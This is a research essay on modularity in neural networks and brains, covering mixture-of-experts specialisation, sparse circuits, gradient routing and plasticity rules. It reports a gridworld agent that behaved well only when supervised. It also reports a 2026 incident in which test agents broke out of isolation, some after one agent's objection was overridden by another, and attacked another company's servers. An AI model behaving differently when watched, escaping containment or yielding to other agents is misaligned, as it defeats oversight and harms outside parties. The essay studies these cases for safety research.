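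Herbst and colleagues think researchers were looking for the wrong kind of speciality. They used a language model to describe what hundreds of experts do, and found that many had narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They tested 30 experts on new prompts written to fit the descriptions. An expert was usually among the main contributors to the predicted word on its own prompts. The router did not select it in 80% of cases on prompts meant for other experts.

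Lasy and colleagues found that a single expert often has several unrelated functions. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks a model's activity down into features. For each expert they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, and sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features covered about 11 groups on average, compared with 16.6 for a random selection. They argue that an expert devoted to one subject should cover a single group. That standard seems too strict, because a subject as broad as medicine could easily cover several groups, but 11 is still a lot. The likely reason, as with superposition, is that topics that rarely occur together can share an expert.

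Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the most convincing attempt to reconcile these findings in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, which examines individual neurons within the experts. They scored every neuron in six models by how much it added to its layer's output, taking the router's weights into account, and selected the top 6.25% for each of nine kinds of text, which differed in subject, language or format. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Chance alone would give about 6%.

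These neurons are spread unevenly across experts that also serve other kinds of text. For a given kind, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that were important only to it, and the router tended to favour those experts for that kind of text. So the models do specialise by subject, but the boundaries between experts are a poor guide to where. Format also mattered, since even within the same subject or language, multiple-choice questions and text for writing tasks shared only 35% of their top neurons on average. This adds to the doubt about a committee found with multiple-choice questions.

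Developers can train experts to specialise by subject. In EMO, the model built by Wang, Bhagia and Min, the router had to select experts for all the tokens in a document from a shared pool. The pool consisted of the experts with the highest average router probabilities across the document, and its size varied at random during training. Groups of experts for subjects such as mathematics and code formed without anyone labelling the documents.

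When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy, compared with about 10 for an ordinary mixture. With an eighth of the experts, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary mixture about 15. The tradeoff is that the full EMO model scored lower than the full ordinary mixture on four of the five sets of tests, and about one point lower on average across all five, although Wang, Bhagia and Min say that the two match.

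EMO also required balancing the experts over a much larger and more varied batch than usual. Developers often compute the balancing term over a few documents at a time, which pushes tokens from the same document towards different experts. Ordinary mixtures may therefore lack subject experts partly because of this training shortcut, rather than because subject experts are a bad idea.

### Four experts named after brain networks

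AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, went further by choosing the specialities in advance, based on brain networks. Their model, MiCRo, has four experts in each layer. The language expert corresponds to the brain's language network, and the logic expert to the multiple demand network, which responds more strongly as a task gets harder. The social expert corresponds to the theory of mind network, which people use to work out what others believe or intend. The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people remember events or let their minds wander.

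The researchers started from existing language models and copied each whole transformer block four times, including its attention layer. The router picks one copy per token, so the computation stays close to that of the original model, although the blocks now contain four times as many weights. Training then has three stages:

1. AlKhamissi and colleagues assembled 3,055 worked answers to problems in logic, social understanding and world knowledge. GPT-4o labelled each phrase with the expert it should belong to, and each expert trained on its own phrases.
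2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same answers.
3. They trained the whole model on about 939,000 general examples, with nothing to keep the experts apart.

The specialities persisted through the third stage. Social questions still went mainly to the social expert and arithmetic to the logic expert, although the early layers sent nearly everything to the language expert.

The final version of the paper compares MiCRo with two controls, each trained on the same total amount of data. One is a dense model, and the other, a "mixture of blocks", has the same four-expert architecture as MiCRo but no training to make the experts specialise. The table gives percentage accuracy for two sizes of Llama 3.2. GSM8K and Minerva Math test mathematics, MMLU consists of exam questions, and BBH is a set of varied, difficult reasoning tasks. The last column is the average of the four.

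| Base model | Version | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MMLU | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | Dense | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 | 25.4 |
| 1 billion weights | Unspecialised experts | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 22.2 |
| 1 billion weights | MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 25.1 |
| 3 billion weights | Dense | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 | 41.3 |
| 3 billion weights | Unspecialised experts | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 37.8 |
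| 3 billion weights | MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 | 39.4 |

MiCRo beats the unspecialised experts at both sizes but does not beat the dense model at either. In these two cases, splitting the network lowered performance, and specialisation recovered some or most of the loss. According to the abstract, MiCRo "outperforms or matches" comparable baselines. This description is fair for the smaller model but generous for the larger one, which trails the dense version by 3.2 points on MMLU, where the standard error is 0.4.

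Other base models gave different results. MiCRo had the best average of the three versions on a model with 135 million weights, but the unspecialised experts did best on one with 360 million. After further training on preferred and rejected answers, MiCRo scored 26.8, compared with 25.4 for the dense version of the smaller Llama model.

The 2025 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* had reported more favourable results for its specialised model, MiCRo. With the smaller Llama model, MiCRo averaged 36.3 across six benchmarks, compared with 35.8 for the dense model and 33.6 for a control in which the first stage assigned sentences to experts at random. One of the six, ToMi, does not appear in the table. It tests reasoning about other people's beliefs, and MiCRo scored 59.2 on it, compared with 55.8 for the dense model.

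MiCRo's scores on the four benchmarks in the table are identical in the two versions of the paper. The dense model's average rose from 24.8 to 25.4, which was enough to overturn MiCRo's small lead. In the final version, the dense model was trained on a mixture that contained the curated answers twice, to match the total amount of data MiCRo had seen.

Neither control gives the experts non-biological specialities, such as school subjects or groups found by a clustering algorithm, so the results can't show whether the brain's division is better than another. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that their method could work with other divisions.

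The ablations give stronger evidence that the experts have different functions. Removing the logic expert caused large drops on both mathematics tests, whereas removing the social expert slightly improved the scores. Removing the language expert hurt performance on most tasks. The researchers also report gains on MMLU and BBH from removing an expert, but for each group of tasks they took the best result from removing one expert or none. Choosing after seeing the scores makes the gains look larger than a user could expect.

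Removing experts can also steer the model. Keeping only the language expert and one other changed the style of the answers, and removing the social expert made them more analytical and less sympathetic. The evidence consists of individual examples, so it is hard to tell how reliable the effect is.

Specialisation also depended on the architecture. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried the more common kind of mixture of experts, in which the experts share an attention layer and only the part after it is copied. The Llama model with 1 billion weights still specialised as intended, but the versions with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights did not. Two smaller models specialised partly, often defaulting to the language expert. When the experts were whole blocks, the method worked up to 3 billion weights, the largest size they tried. Most large deployed mixtures share their attention layers, so these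 failures are a serious obstacle to using the method on them.

### Whether modules help a network recombine what it knows

Advocates hope that modular networks will save computation and also achieve *compositional generalisation*, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a network that has learned about white spheres and red cubes should recognise a white cube. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations, but a network with one module for colour and another for shape has to learn only the 20 individual colours and shapes.

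Salatiello makes the broadest case for building such networks, starting from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. Salatiello argues that good assumptions therefore have to fit the problem, and that a system made of problem-specific modules is the natural way to supply them. The theorem supports this argument less than it seems to, because it concerns all possible problems, most of which are patternless. The problems people care about have a lot in common, and a general-purpose network can exploit that, as large language models do. Choosing to use modules is also an assumption about the problem, so the theorem applies to that choice as well.

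Salatiello also counts the ordinary layers of a deep network as modules. By that definition, nearly every successful AI system is modular, so the success of these systems can't show that more sharply separated modules would help.

Salatiello cites experiments, including *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022), as showing that modular networks recombine skills well only when the designer knows how the task divides and can assign modules to match. In more realistic settings, where nobody supplies the division, the modules often fail to specialise and the networks show no consistent advantage.

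Salatiello cites a study of modularity and scaling by Boopathy and colleagues (2025) as evidence that modular networks can learn from fewer examples than undivided ones, but also to support the view that the learning method has to discover the hidden structure of the task. Learning from fewer examples therefore depends on finding the right modules.

Even when a task's subtasks are known, one module per subtask can be too fine a division. Salatiello describes work by Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) in which modules that each handled a group of related subtasks could do better, probably because learning one subtask helps with related ones. Csordás and colleagues (2020) looked for modules in networks that had not been designed with any. They found subnetworks for particular subtasks, but the networks did not reuse them when the same rule appeared in a new combination.

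The language models fit this pattern reasonably well. MiCRo's division into modules came from GPT-4o's labels, and EMO got a hint from document boundaries. An ordinary mixture of experts gets neither, and its experts mostly don't correspond to subjects. But none of the three comparisons tested whether the model could recombine its skills in new ways, so they are evidence only about how specialities form.

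Some of the evidence for brain-like modules is much more preliminary. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, by Prerna Luthra, proposes separate encoders for sight, sound and language, joined by a shared workspace and by feedback from later stages to earlier ones. Luthra did not build this system. The paper's experiment compared one sparse autoencoder of 1,024 features with four of 256 features each, using an existing language model's activity on 200 short texts, 50 from each of four categories. Luthra assigned each text to the correct one of the four smaller autoencoders by hand.

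The overlap between the features active for different texts in the same category rose from 55.7% to 71.1%. Each small autoencoder had trained only on texts from its own category, so some increase is unsurprising. The increase might also come from having fewer features to choose from. Luthra trained a single 256-feature autoencoder to check for this and states in the main text that the gain holds at matched capacity, but according to the appendix, the overlap was never measured for that control. The experiment also did not test whether the division made the model any better at a task.

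## Whether separate modules make a network easier to understand and align

Modules could be useful even if they don't improve test scores. If the parts of a network interact only weakly, an engineer should be able to understand one part without understanding the others, and change or delete it without breaking them. Some researchers also want to put an AI system's motives in a separate module, because they think the brain is organized this way.

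### Making long connections costly

Engineers draw the boundaries of experts in advance. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) wanted modules to form without preset boundaries. They started from a contrast with brains, where long nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals, so it is more efficient for neurons that work together to be close together. Artificial neurons have no location. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so ordinary training doesn't favour orderly arrangements over tangled ones.

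Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position, usually on a flat sheet with one row per layer, and adds the cost of the wiring to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|.$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much wiring matters compared with the task. The full version also penalises the constants that shift each neuron's threshold. The penalty pulls a connection that spans three units of distance towards zero three times as strongly as one that spans a single unit, so the longer connection remains only if it is very useful.

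Gradient descent changes weights gradually and can get stuck with an important neuron on the wrong side of the sheet. So the method periodically tries swapping the most important neurons with others in their layer, and keeps a swap if it reduces the wiring cost.

One of the test networks had to learn two formulas at once, one using inputs 2 and 4 and the other using inputs 1 and 3. It split into two separate strands that are clearly visible in a drawing of its connections. Another network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. It formed three modules, and when the researchers disabled one, accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which. These modules were also easy to see, but it was harder to work out how they cooperate. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting. But a vote among three reliable voters would usually still be right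 after losing one, so I read the modules as three partial answers that are right only when added together.

The loss in performance was mostly small. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits and stayed at 100% on three other tasks. On the three formula tasks, the error grew by a factor of 1.3 to 11 but remained low.

The researchers also trained a network with the usual penalty on large weights, which ignores distance. It became sparse but not modular, which is decent evidence that the distance term matters. However, they judged largely by eye that the full method gives the most interpretable network. Randomly changing the starting weights by about one millionth also noticeably changed the wiring near the output, so a map of one trained network may not fit the next.

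All of these experiments ran on an ordinary computer processor in two hours or less, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works on larger problems. *Growing Brains* (2023) applied it to a tiny recurrent network, which had 400 hidden neurons and fed its activity back into itself, on 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the method produced brain-like anatomical modules in such networks without making them perform worse. According to the subtitle of *Growing Brains*, structural and functional modularity emerged together, which mostly didn't happen in Béna and Goodman's experiments. One possible reason is that Béna and Goodman fixed the wiring beforehand, while in *Growing Brains* it could develop along with the division of labour.

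### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a simpler method, without positions or distances, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections should be less able to contribute to many unrelated tasks.

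They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else in the model was fixed at its average activity. A circuit here is a set of neurons and other small components, together with the connections between them. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

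The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the closing mark belongs. Gao and colleagues also found that removing only the circuits from the models badly damaged performance on the tasks.

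A better test of understanding is whether it lets us predict a model's mistakes. In one model, the circuit for closing lists within lists estimates how deeply nested the text is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the average until the model treats a nested list as if it were not nested. Long lists did cause this error, and they also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

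I hesitate to call these circuits modules, though. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections. The circuits are small but not well isolated, so they fail Simon's test of near-decomposability. A researcher can read a circuit to understand how the network does a particular task, but can't assume that editing it will leave other tasks unaffected.

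Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They took about a day to explain each circuit by hand. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its capability and its interpretability, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of dense models.

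One way to avoid the extra compute that sparse models need is to use a sparse model as a guide to a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, along with bridges that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. The effect was weaker in their other test, and both tests used dense models with only four layers.

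### Putting knowledge where someone can delete it

Engineers don't have to understand how a part works in order to remove it, provided they know what is in it. *Gradient routing* tries to guarantee this by deciding during training which parts of a network may learn from which text. The network processes every example, but backpropagation reaches only the permitted parts. In its simplest form, this adds a switch to the usual rule for updating a weight:

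$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m_w(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial w}.$$

The switch $m_w(z)$ is 1 if example $z$ may change the weight $w$, and 0 otherwise. After training, the developer deletes the part that learned the unwanted subject.

Filtering the unwanted text out of the training data would be simpler, but no filter catches all of it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method can cope with missing labels through an effect called *absorption*. Once the chosen part of the network contains features that help with a subject, the model tends to use them on unlabelled text about that subject too. This reduces the prediction errors, so training does less to teach the subject to the rest of the network. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal state, and that number also became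 associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

They then tried to remove stories about trees and forests from a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. When only some of the tree stories had labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at all other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed. When every tree story had a label, the removal was hardest to undo by retraining if they had used filtering.

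In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so this initially damaged general ability more than virology. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text, then retrained it on two virology examples to test how much of the lost virology ability would return. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. An increase of 0.18 means the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability on average. The method affected virology more than other subjects, but the model retained a good deal of virology knowledge.

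Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and called the new version *selective gradient masking*. The original method blocked signals on their way back through the network, which also distorted what the permitted parts learned. The new version computes all the slopes normally, then cancels the forbidden updates. It also switches off the removable part while the network processes text labelled as safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with no clear label trains the whole network.

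Shilov and colleagues first removed Spanish from a model with 64 million weights that had been trained on stories in English and Spanish. They had left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leak shrank as the model grew from 8 million weights to 64 million, but this range is narrow for predicting anything about a large model.

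They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. This reduced the model's general knowledge as much as cutting its training computation by about 5% would have. The model also got worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment, scoring below a model trained without biology articles but above one trained without articles on any of the four subjects.

To see whether the biology had really gone, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched a model that had never had anything removed:

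| How biology was removed | Steps to relearn it | Biology text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out all four subjects | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

The unlearning method in the first row scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. Its effect disappeared quickly, whereas the masked model needed about two thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained to relearn the subject. That is as good as strict filtering, and expecting more would be unreasonable, since even a model that has never read about biology can learn it. Some of the masked model's early resistance may come from its being slightly weaker overall. In a comparison that allowed for this, its relearning eventually converged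 with that of the model trained without biology articles.

Removing knowledge from a finished model seems to be much harder. Cloud and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lo and colleagues in which language models quickly relearned a concept after researchers pruned the neurons associated with it. If those neurons stay deleted, the concept has to return in other neurons. Cloud and colleagues suggest that it is hard to find exactly the right part to remove after training. A search may identify the neurons that contribute most to a concept but miss others that retain enough of it for the model to relearn the rest.

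Shilov and colleagues did not remove any dangerous ability, and their models were too small for tests of such abilities to be very informative. They also expect that a user could restore the deleted information by putting it in the prompt. People can label documents that are in Spanish or about biology, but it is much harder to identify the documents that would lead a model to deceive or to want to avoid oversight.

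The experiment by Cloud and colleagues that most resembled an alignment problem was a game on a grid of 25 squares. An agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to choose the diamond. The training process detected which one the agent reached only some of the time, and the agent could detect when it was being supervised. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts when supervised and to visit nearby ones when unsupervised.

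Cloud and colleagues gave another agent two experts. They routed what it learned from supervised visits to diamonds into one expert and what it learned from supervised visits to ghosts into the other, then kept only the diamond expert. With 5% supervision, the agent did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much. This is a real but tiny success for modules as an alignment method, and it depends on the remaining expert behaving sensibly by itself, which the researchers say won't be true in general.

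### A small set of drives and a large learner

The diamond and ghost experts were equals, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, are interested in an unequal division, in which a small part of the brain supplies the motives and a much larger part learns how to satisfy them.

Byrnes calls the two parts the steering subsystem and the learning subsystem, and estimates that the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes as a relatively static set of rules produced by evolution. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes compares the innate drives to the reward function in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for its actions. The drives score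 pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and the rest of the brain learns how to respond.

In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), Zador applies the idea to a recent failure. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the others. They broke out, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went back to work when another urged it on. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules and did not care. By his working definitions, a system *knows* that an action is harmful if some part of its internal state represents the harm, and *cares* if this information affects how it acts.

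These definitions are useful because researchers can test them by looking for the internal state that represents harm, strengthening or suppressing it, and seeing whether the agent acts differently. But the definition of caring doesn't require an agent to avoid harm, so a saboteur who chose targets because attacking them was harmful would also count as caring. The definition also has to allow for degrees, since a few agents walked away and the agent that objected cared only until another one argued with it.

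Zador's advice is to copy the brain, where a small set of wants keeps durable control over a much larger cognitive system. For this to work as advice to engineers, four things have to be true:

1. Brains really do have a small, mostly fixed system of drives that is distinct from the system that learns.
2. The drives stay in control however much the rest of the brain learns.
3. They stay in control because they are separate.
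4. Engineers can build such a system for AI and put the right drives in it.

Byrnes's argument requires less than this, because it is mainly about AI that nobody has built yet. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues that human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is different from language models and more powerful than they are. If someone builds such a learner, it will need a reward function, whether or not separate drives would improve today's chatbots.

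### How separate are the drives?

The division between the learning and steering subsystems exists, but it doesn't look much like modularity. Asterisk notes that the steering structures have some plasticity and that the cortex gets part of its ability from its inherited architecture. The two subsystems also interact constantly. The hypothalamus can't interpret text, so if a letter from the bank makes someone's heart race, the learned part of the brain must have sent it a signal that depends on what the letter means. In Byrnes's account, circuits in the learning subsystem learn to predict certain signals just before they arrive, and form a loop with the drives. By Simon's definition, parts that interact this strongly are not separate modules. The steering subsystem differs from the learning subsystem in how little experience changes it, and an engineer could copy that by freezing some of a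 network's weights, wherever they are.

### Contraception and overeating

Hunger returns every day regardless of what a person has learned. But people diet, keep religious fasts and occasionally starve themselves for a political cause, so learned commitments can overrule it. People can also take drugs that suppress their appetite. In that case the learning part of the brain alters the steering part, which one would not want a capable AI system to do.

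Contraception shows a different problem. Evolution favoured a desire for sex because it led to children. The desire is as strong as ever, but people who use contraception satisfy it without having children. The drive has kept control in one sense, but a developer in evolution's position would consider this a failure of control, because the developer wants the result that the drive was supposed to produce.

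Overeating is similar. A taste for sugar and fat helped people survive when food was scarce, but it harms many people now that food is cheap. Byrnes argues in *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback* that hunger is feedback control only in a loose sense, with no clear target for the body to compare itself with. If he is right, the same drive can lead to a healthy weight in one environment and an unhealthy one in another. Someone who knows that another helping will harm them and eats it anyway also meets Zador's definition of knowing without caring, so the brain, which is meant to supply the solution, has the same problem as the agents.

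A defender can reply that these failures come from evolution's choice of drives, not from the arrangement. Evolution has no foresight and takes many generations to correct a mistake, while developers can test a system and revise it. I think this reply is good but incomplete. Before reliable contraception existed, a test would have found that the desire for sex dependably led to children. That changed only when people became clever enough to separate the two, and a developer who tests an AI system before it becomes similarly capable could miss a similar gap.

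### Would separation make the difference?

If human drives are durable, separation may not be the reason. They are also hard for experience to alter, they send signals throughout life, and the body enforces them, since a person who ignores hunger for long enough dies. These features occur together in the brain, so it is difficult to tell which one explains any durability. Today's language models have none of them. Developers reward helpful and harmless behaviour in a final round of training that changes the same weights as earlier training, and further fine-tuning can erode the result.

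The experiments on deletion suggest that separation could even make alignment easier to undo. Shilov and colleagues concentrated knowledge of biology in a small part of a network so that they could remove it in one step. If a model's concern for people were in a small, known part, anyone with access to the weights could remove it just as easily. Concern spread through the whole network would be harder to inspect but might also be harder to remove. This matters most for models whose weights are public.

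Some AI systems already use a small, separate classifier to screen a model's output. Shilov and colleagues point out that determined attackers can get around such classifiers. The classifiers are also a poor test of Zador's proposal, because they can block an answer without giving the model a drive to produce a better one. The gridworld agent had separate goals, and removing individual experts from AlKhamissi and colleagues' brain-labelled model changed its style, but neither the agent nor the model had a fixed system of drives governing a larger learner.

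No one seems to have tested the effect of separation by comparing three models trained on the same data and with the same values. The first would have its values in a separate, frozen part that stays active after training. The second would have them mixed into all its weights, as current models do. The third would have frozen weights scattered through the network, to distinguish the effect of separation from that of low plasticity. Researchers could then fine-tune all three on unrelated work, put them under pressure from other agents, and see which still acted on what they knew about harm.

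### Choosing the drives

Such an experiment would not settle which drives to install. Copying all the human drives is unattractive because they include drives for status and revenge, and copying only the kind ones requires knowing how the brain produces kindness. Byrnes calls the safe use of a brain-like learning algorithm an open technical problem.

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If he is right, developers could aim for something narrower than humane drives, such as reliable obedience when a mistake would be disastrous. But they would have to know when that is, which can be hard to predict. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were only supposed to be taking a test.

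## What plasticity is, and why a learning system also needs stability

A model whose values sit in frozen weights would still need other weights that can change, or it could learn nothing new. This capacity for lasting change, plasticity, takes several forms in the brain. (William James applied the word to nerve paths in 1890, according to *Retinal Plasticity*.)

The best-known form of plasticity is a change in the strength of an existing synapse. Neuroscientists call it long-term potentiation when the synapse gets stronger and long-term depression when it gets weaker. In structural plasticity, neurons form new synapses and eliminate old ones. Kampa and Maffei (2026), in *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, point out that these changes take hours to days, which suits memories that have to last.

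Constant change can push a circuit's activity to extremes. Homeostatic plasticity returns it to a working range, for example by weakening all of an overactive neuron's incoming synapses together. Metaplasticity changes how readily a synapse changes, so the same stimulation may strengthen a synapse after one history of activity and do little after another. The equivalent in gradient descent would be changing the step size $\eta$ for a single weight. *Models of Metaplasticity* (Yger and Gilson, 2015) distinguishes metaplasticity from regulation that serves a whole neuron, such as keeping its average firing rate steady.

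### Hebb's rule and Oja's correction

Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. The usual formula is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,y,$$

where $x$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $y$ that of the receiving neuron and $\eta$ the learning rate. The trouble is that a stronger connection makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the connection further. In 1982 Erkki Oja, a computer scientist, added a term that pulls large weights down:

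$$\Delta w = \eta\,(x\,y - w\,y^2).$$

*Hardware Implementation of On‐Chip Hebbian Learning Through Integrated Neuromorphic Architecture* recommends Oja's rule for computer chips, where a physical connection can't grow without limit.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, each with a weight of 0.5, and outputs their weighted sum. The learning rate is 0.1. Input A is active at every step ($x = 1$) and B is inactive ($x = 0$). At the first step the output is 0.5, so Hebb's rule raises A's weight by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Oja's rule raises it by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.0375.

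| Steps | A, Hebb | B, Hebb | A, Oja | B, Oja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 58.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A's weight grows by 10% at every step without limit under Hebb's rule, but settles at 1 under Oja's. Oja's rule also erases B's connection, only because B was silent while A was active. If that connection stored something useful, that information is lost. Keeping activity stable is therefore a different problem from keeping memories stable, and solving the first can make the second worse.

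### Timing and a third signal

Hebb's formula leaves out timing, although a neuron can help make another fire only by firing first. In *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, a synapse typically gets stronger if the sending neuron fires some milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after.

This pattern isn't universal. In *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026) studied synapses in slices of rat brain that connect the cortex to the striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions. They paired the activity of the sending and receiving neurons 100 times, once a second. The synapses strengthened to 131% of their original strength when the receiving neuron fired about 13 milliseconds before the sending one, and weakened to 74% when it fired about 23 milliseconds after, the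 reverse of the usual order. Gaps of about 40 milliseconds or more had no lasting effect. At ten pairings a second, the synapses got stronger whichever neuron fired first.

Neurons in a living brain fire irregularly, and when Dembitskaya and colleagues spaced the pairings irregularly too, the weakening mostly disappeared, even at an average of one pairing a second. Precise timing may therefore matter less in a working brain than in a typical experiment.

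Millisecond rules also leave a gap between synapses and behaviour. A baby reaching for a bottle gets the milk a second or more after the neurons that started the movement have fired. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review rules that bridge this gap. Joint activity leaves a temporary mark at the synapse, called an eligibility trace, and the weight changes only if a third signal arrives before the trace fades. In a simple version,

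$$\frac{de}{dt} = \eta\,x\,y - \frac{e}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = e\,M.$$

Here $e$ is the trace, $\tau$ sets how long it lasts and $M$ is the third signal. Dopamine is the standard candidate for $M$, because its level rises when a reward is larger than expected. A negative $M$ would weaken the synapse. If $\tau$ is one second, 37% of the trace remains after a second and about 2% after four.

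Gerstner and colleagues describe an experiment by Yagishita and colleagues that fits this account well. The experimenters stimulated single synapses in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, made the receiving neuron fire immediately afterwards, and triggered dopamine release at various delays. The synapses grew if dopamine came during the pairing or up to a second later. Dopamine two seconds too early or four seconds too late had no effect. The time limits differ between regions. In the cortex, a drug that mimics noradrenaline could still strengthen synapses five seconds after the pairing.

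In the hippocampus, a region needed for memories of events, *behavioural timescale plasticity* can link an input to a strong electrical response in the receiving neuron even when the two occur several seconds apart. Sometimes a single trial is enough. *Dendritic, delayed, stochastic CaMKII activation in behavioural time scale plasticity* (Jain, Nakahata and colleagues, 2024) reports producing it at a single synapse and classes it as non-Hebbian, because the sending and receiving neurons need not be active together.

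### How backpropagation differs

In all these rules, the change at a synapse depends on the two neurons it joins and perhaps on a chemical signal that reaches many neurons at once. Backpropagation needs a separate error signal for every neuron. For neuron $i$ in a middle layer, this signal is

$$\delta_i = f'(a_i)\sum_k w_{ki}\,\delta_k,$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's total input, $f'$ the slope of its response, and $w_{ki}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer. A weight from neuron $j$ then changes by $-\eta\,\delta_i x_j$. Gerstner and colleagues treat this as a three-factor rule in which the third factor is different for each neuron.

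Backpropagation computes a separate correction for every weight. A burst of dopamine can signal that a whole attempt succeeded, but it can't identify the few neurons that nearly made it fail.

The backward pass also has to use the same weights as the forward pass. Synapses mostly transmit in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, mention this "weight transport problem" as a common reason to think backpropagation is biologically implausible. It may not rule out every scheme of this kind, because Gerstner and colleagues note that networks can still learn when fixed random connections carry the errors backwards, although the result is only similar to backpropagation.

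### The stability-plasticity dilemma

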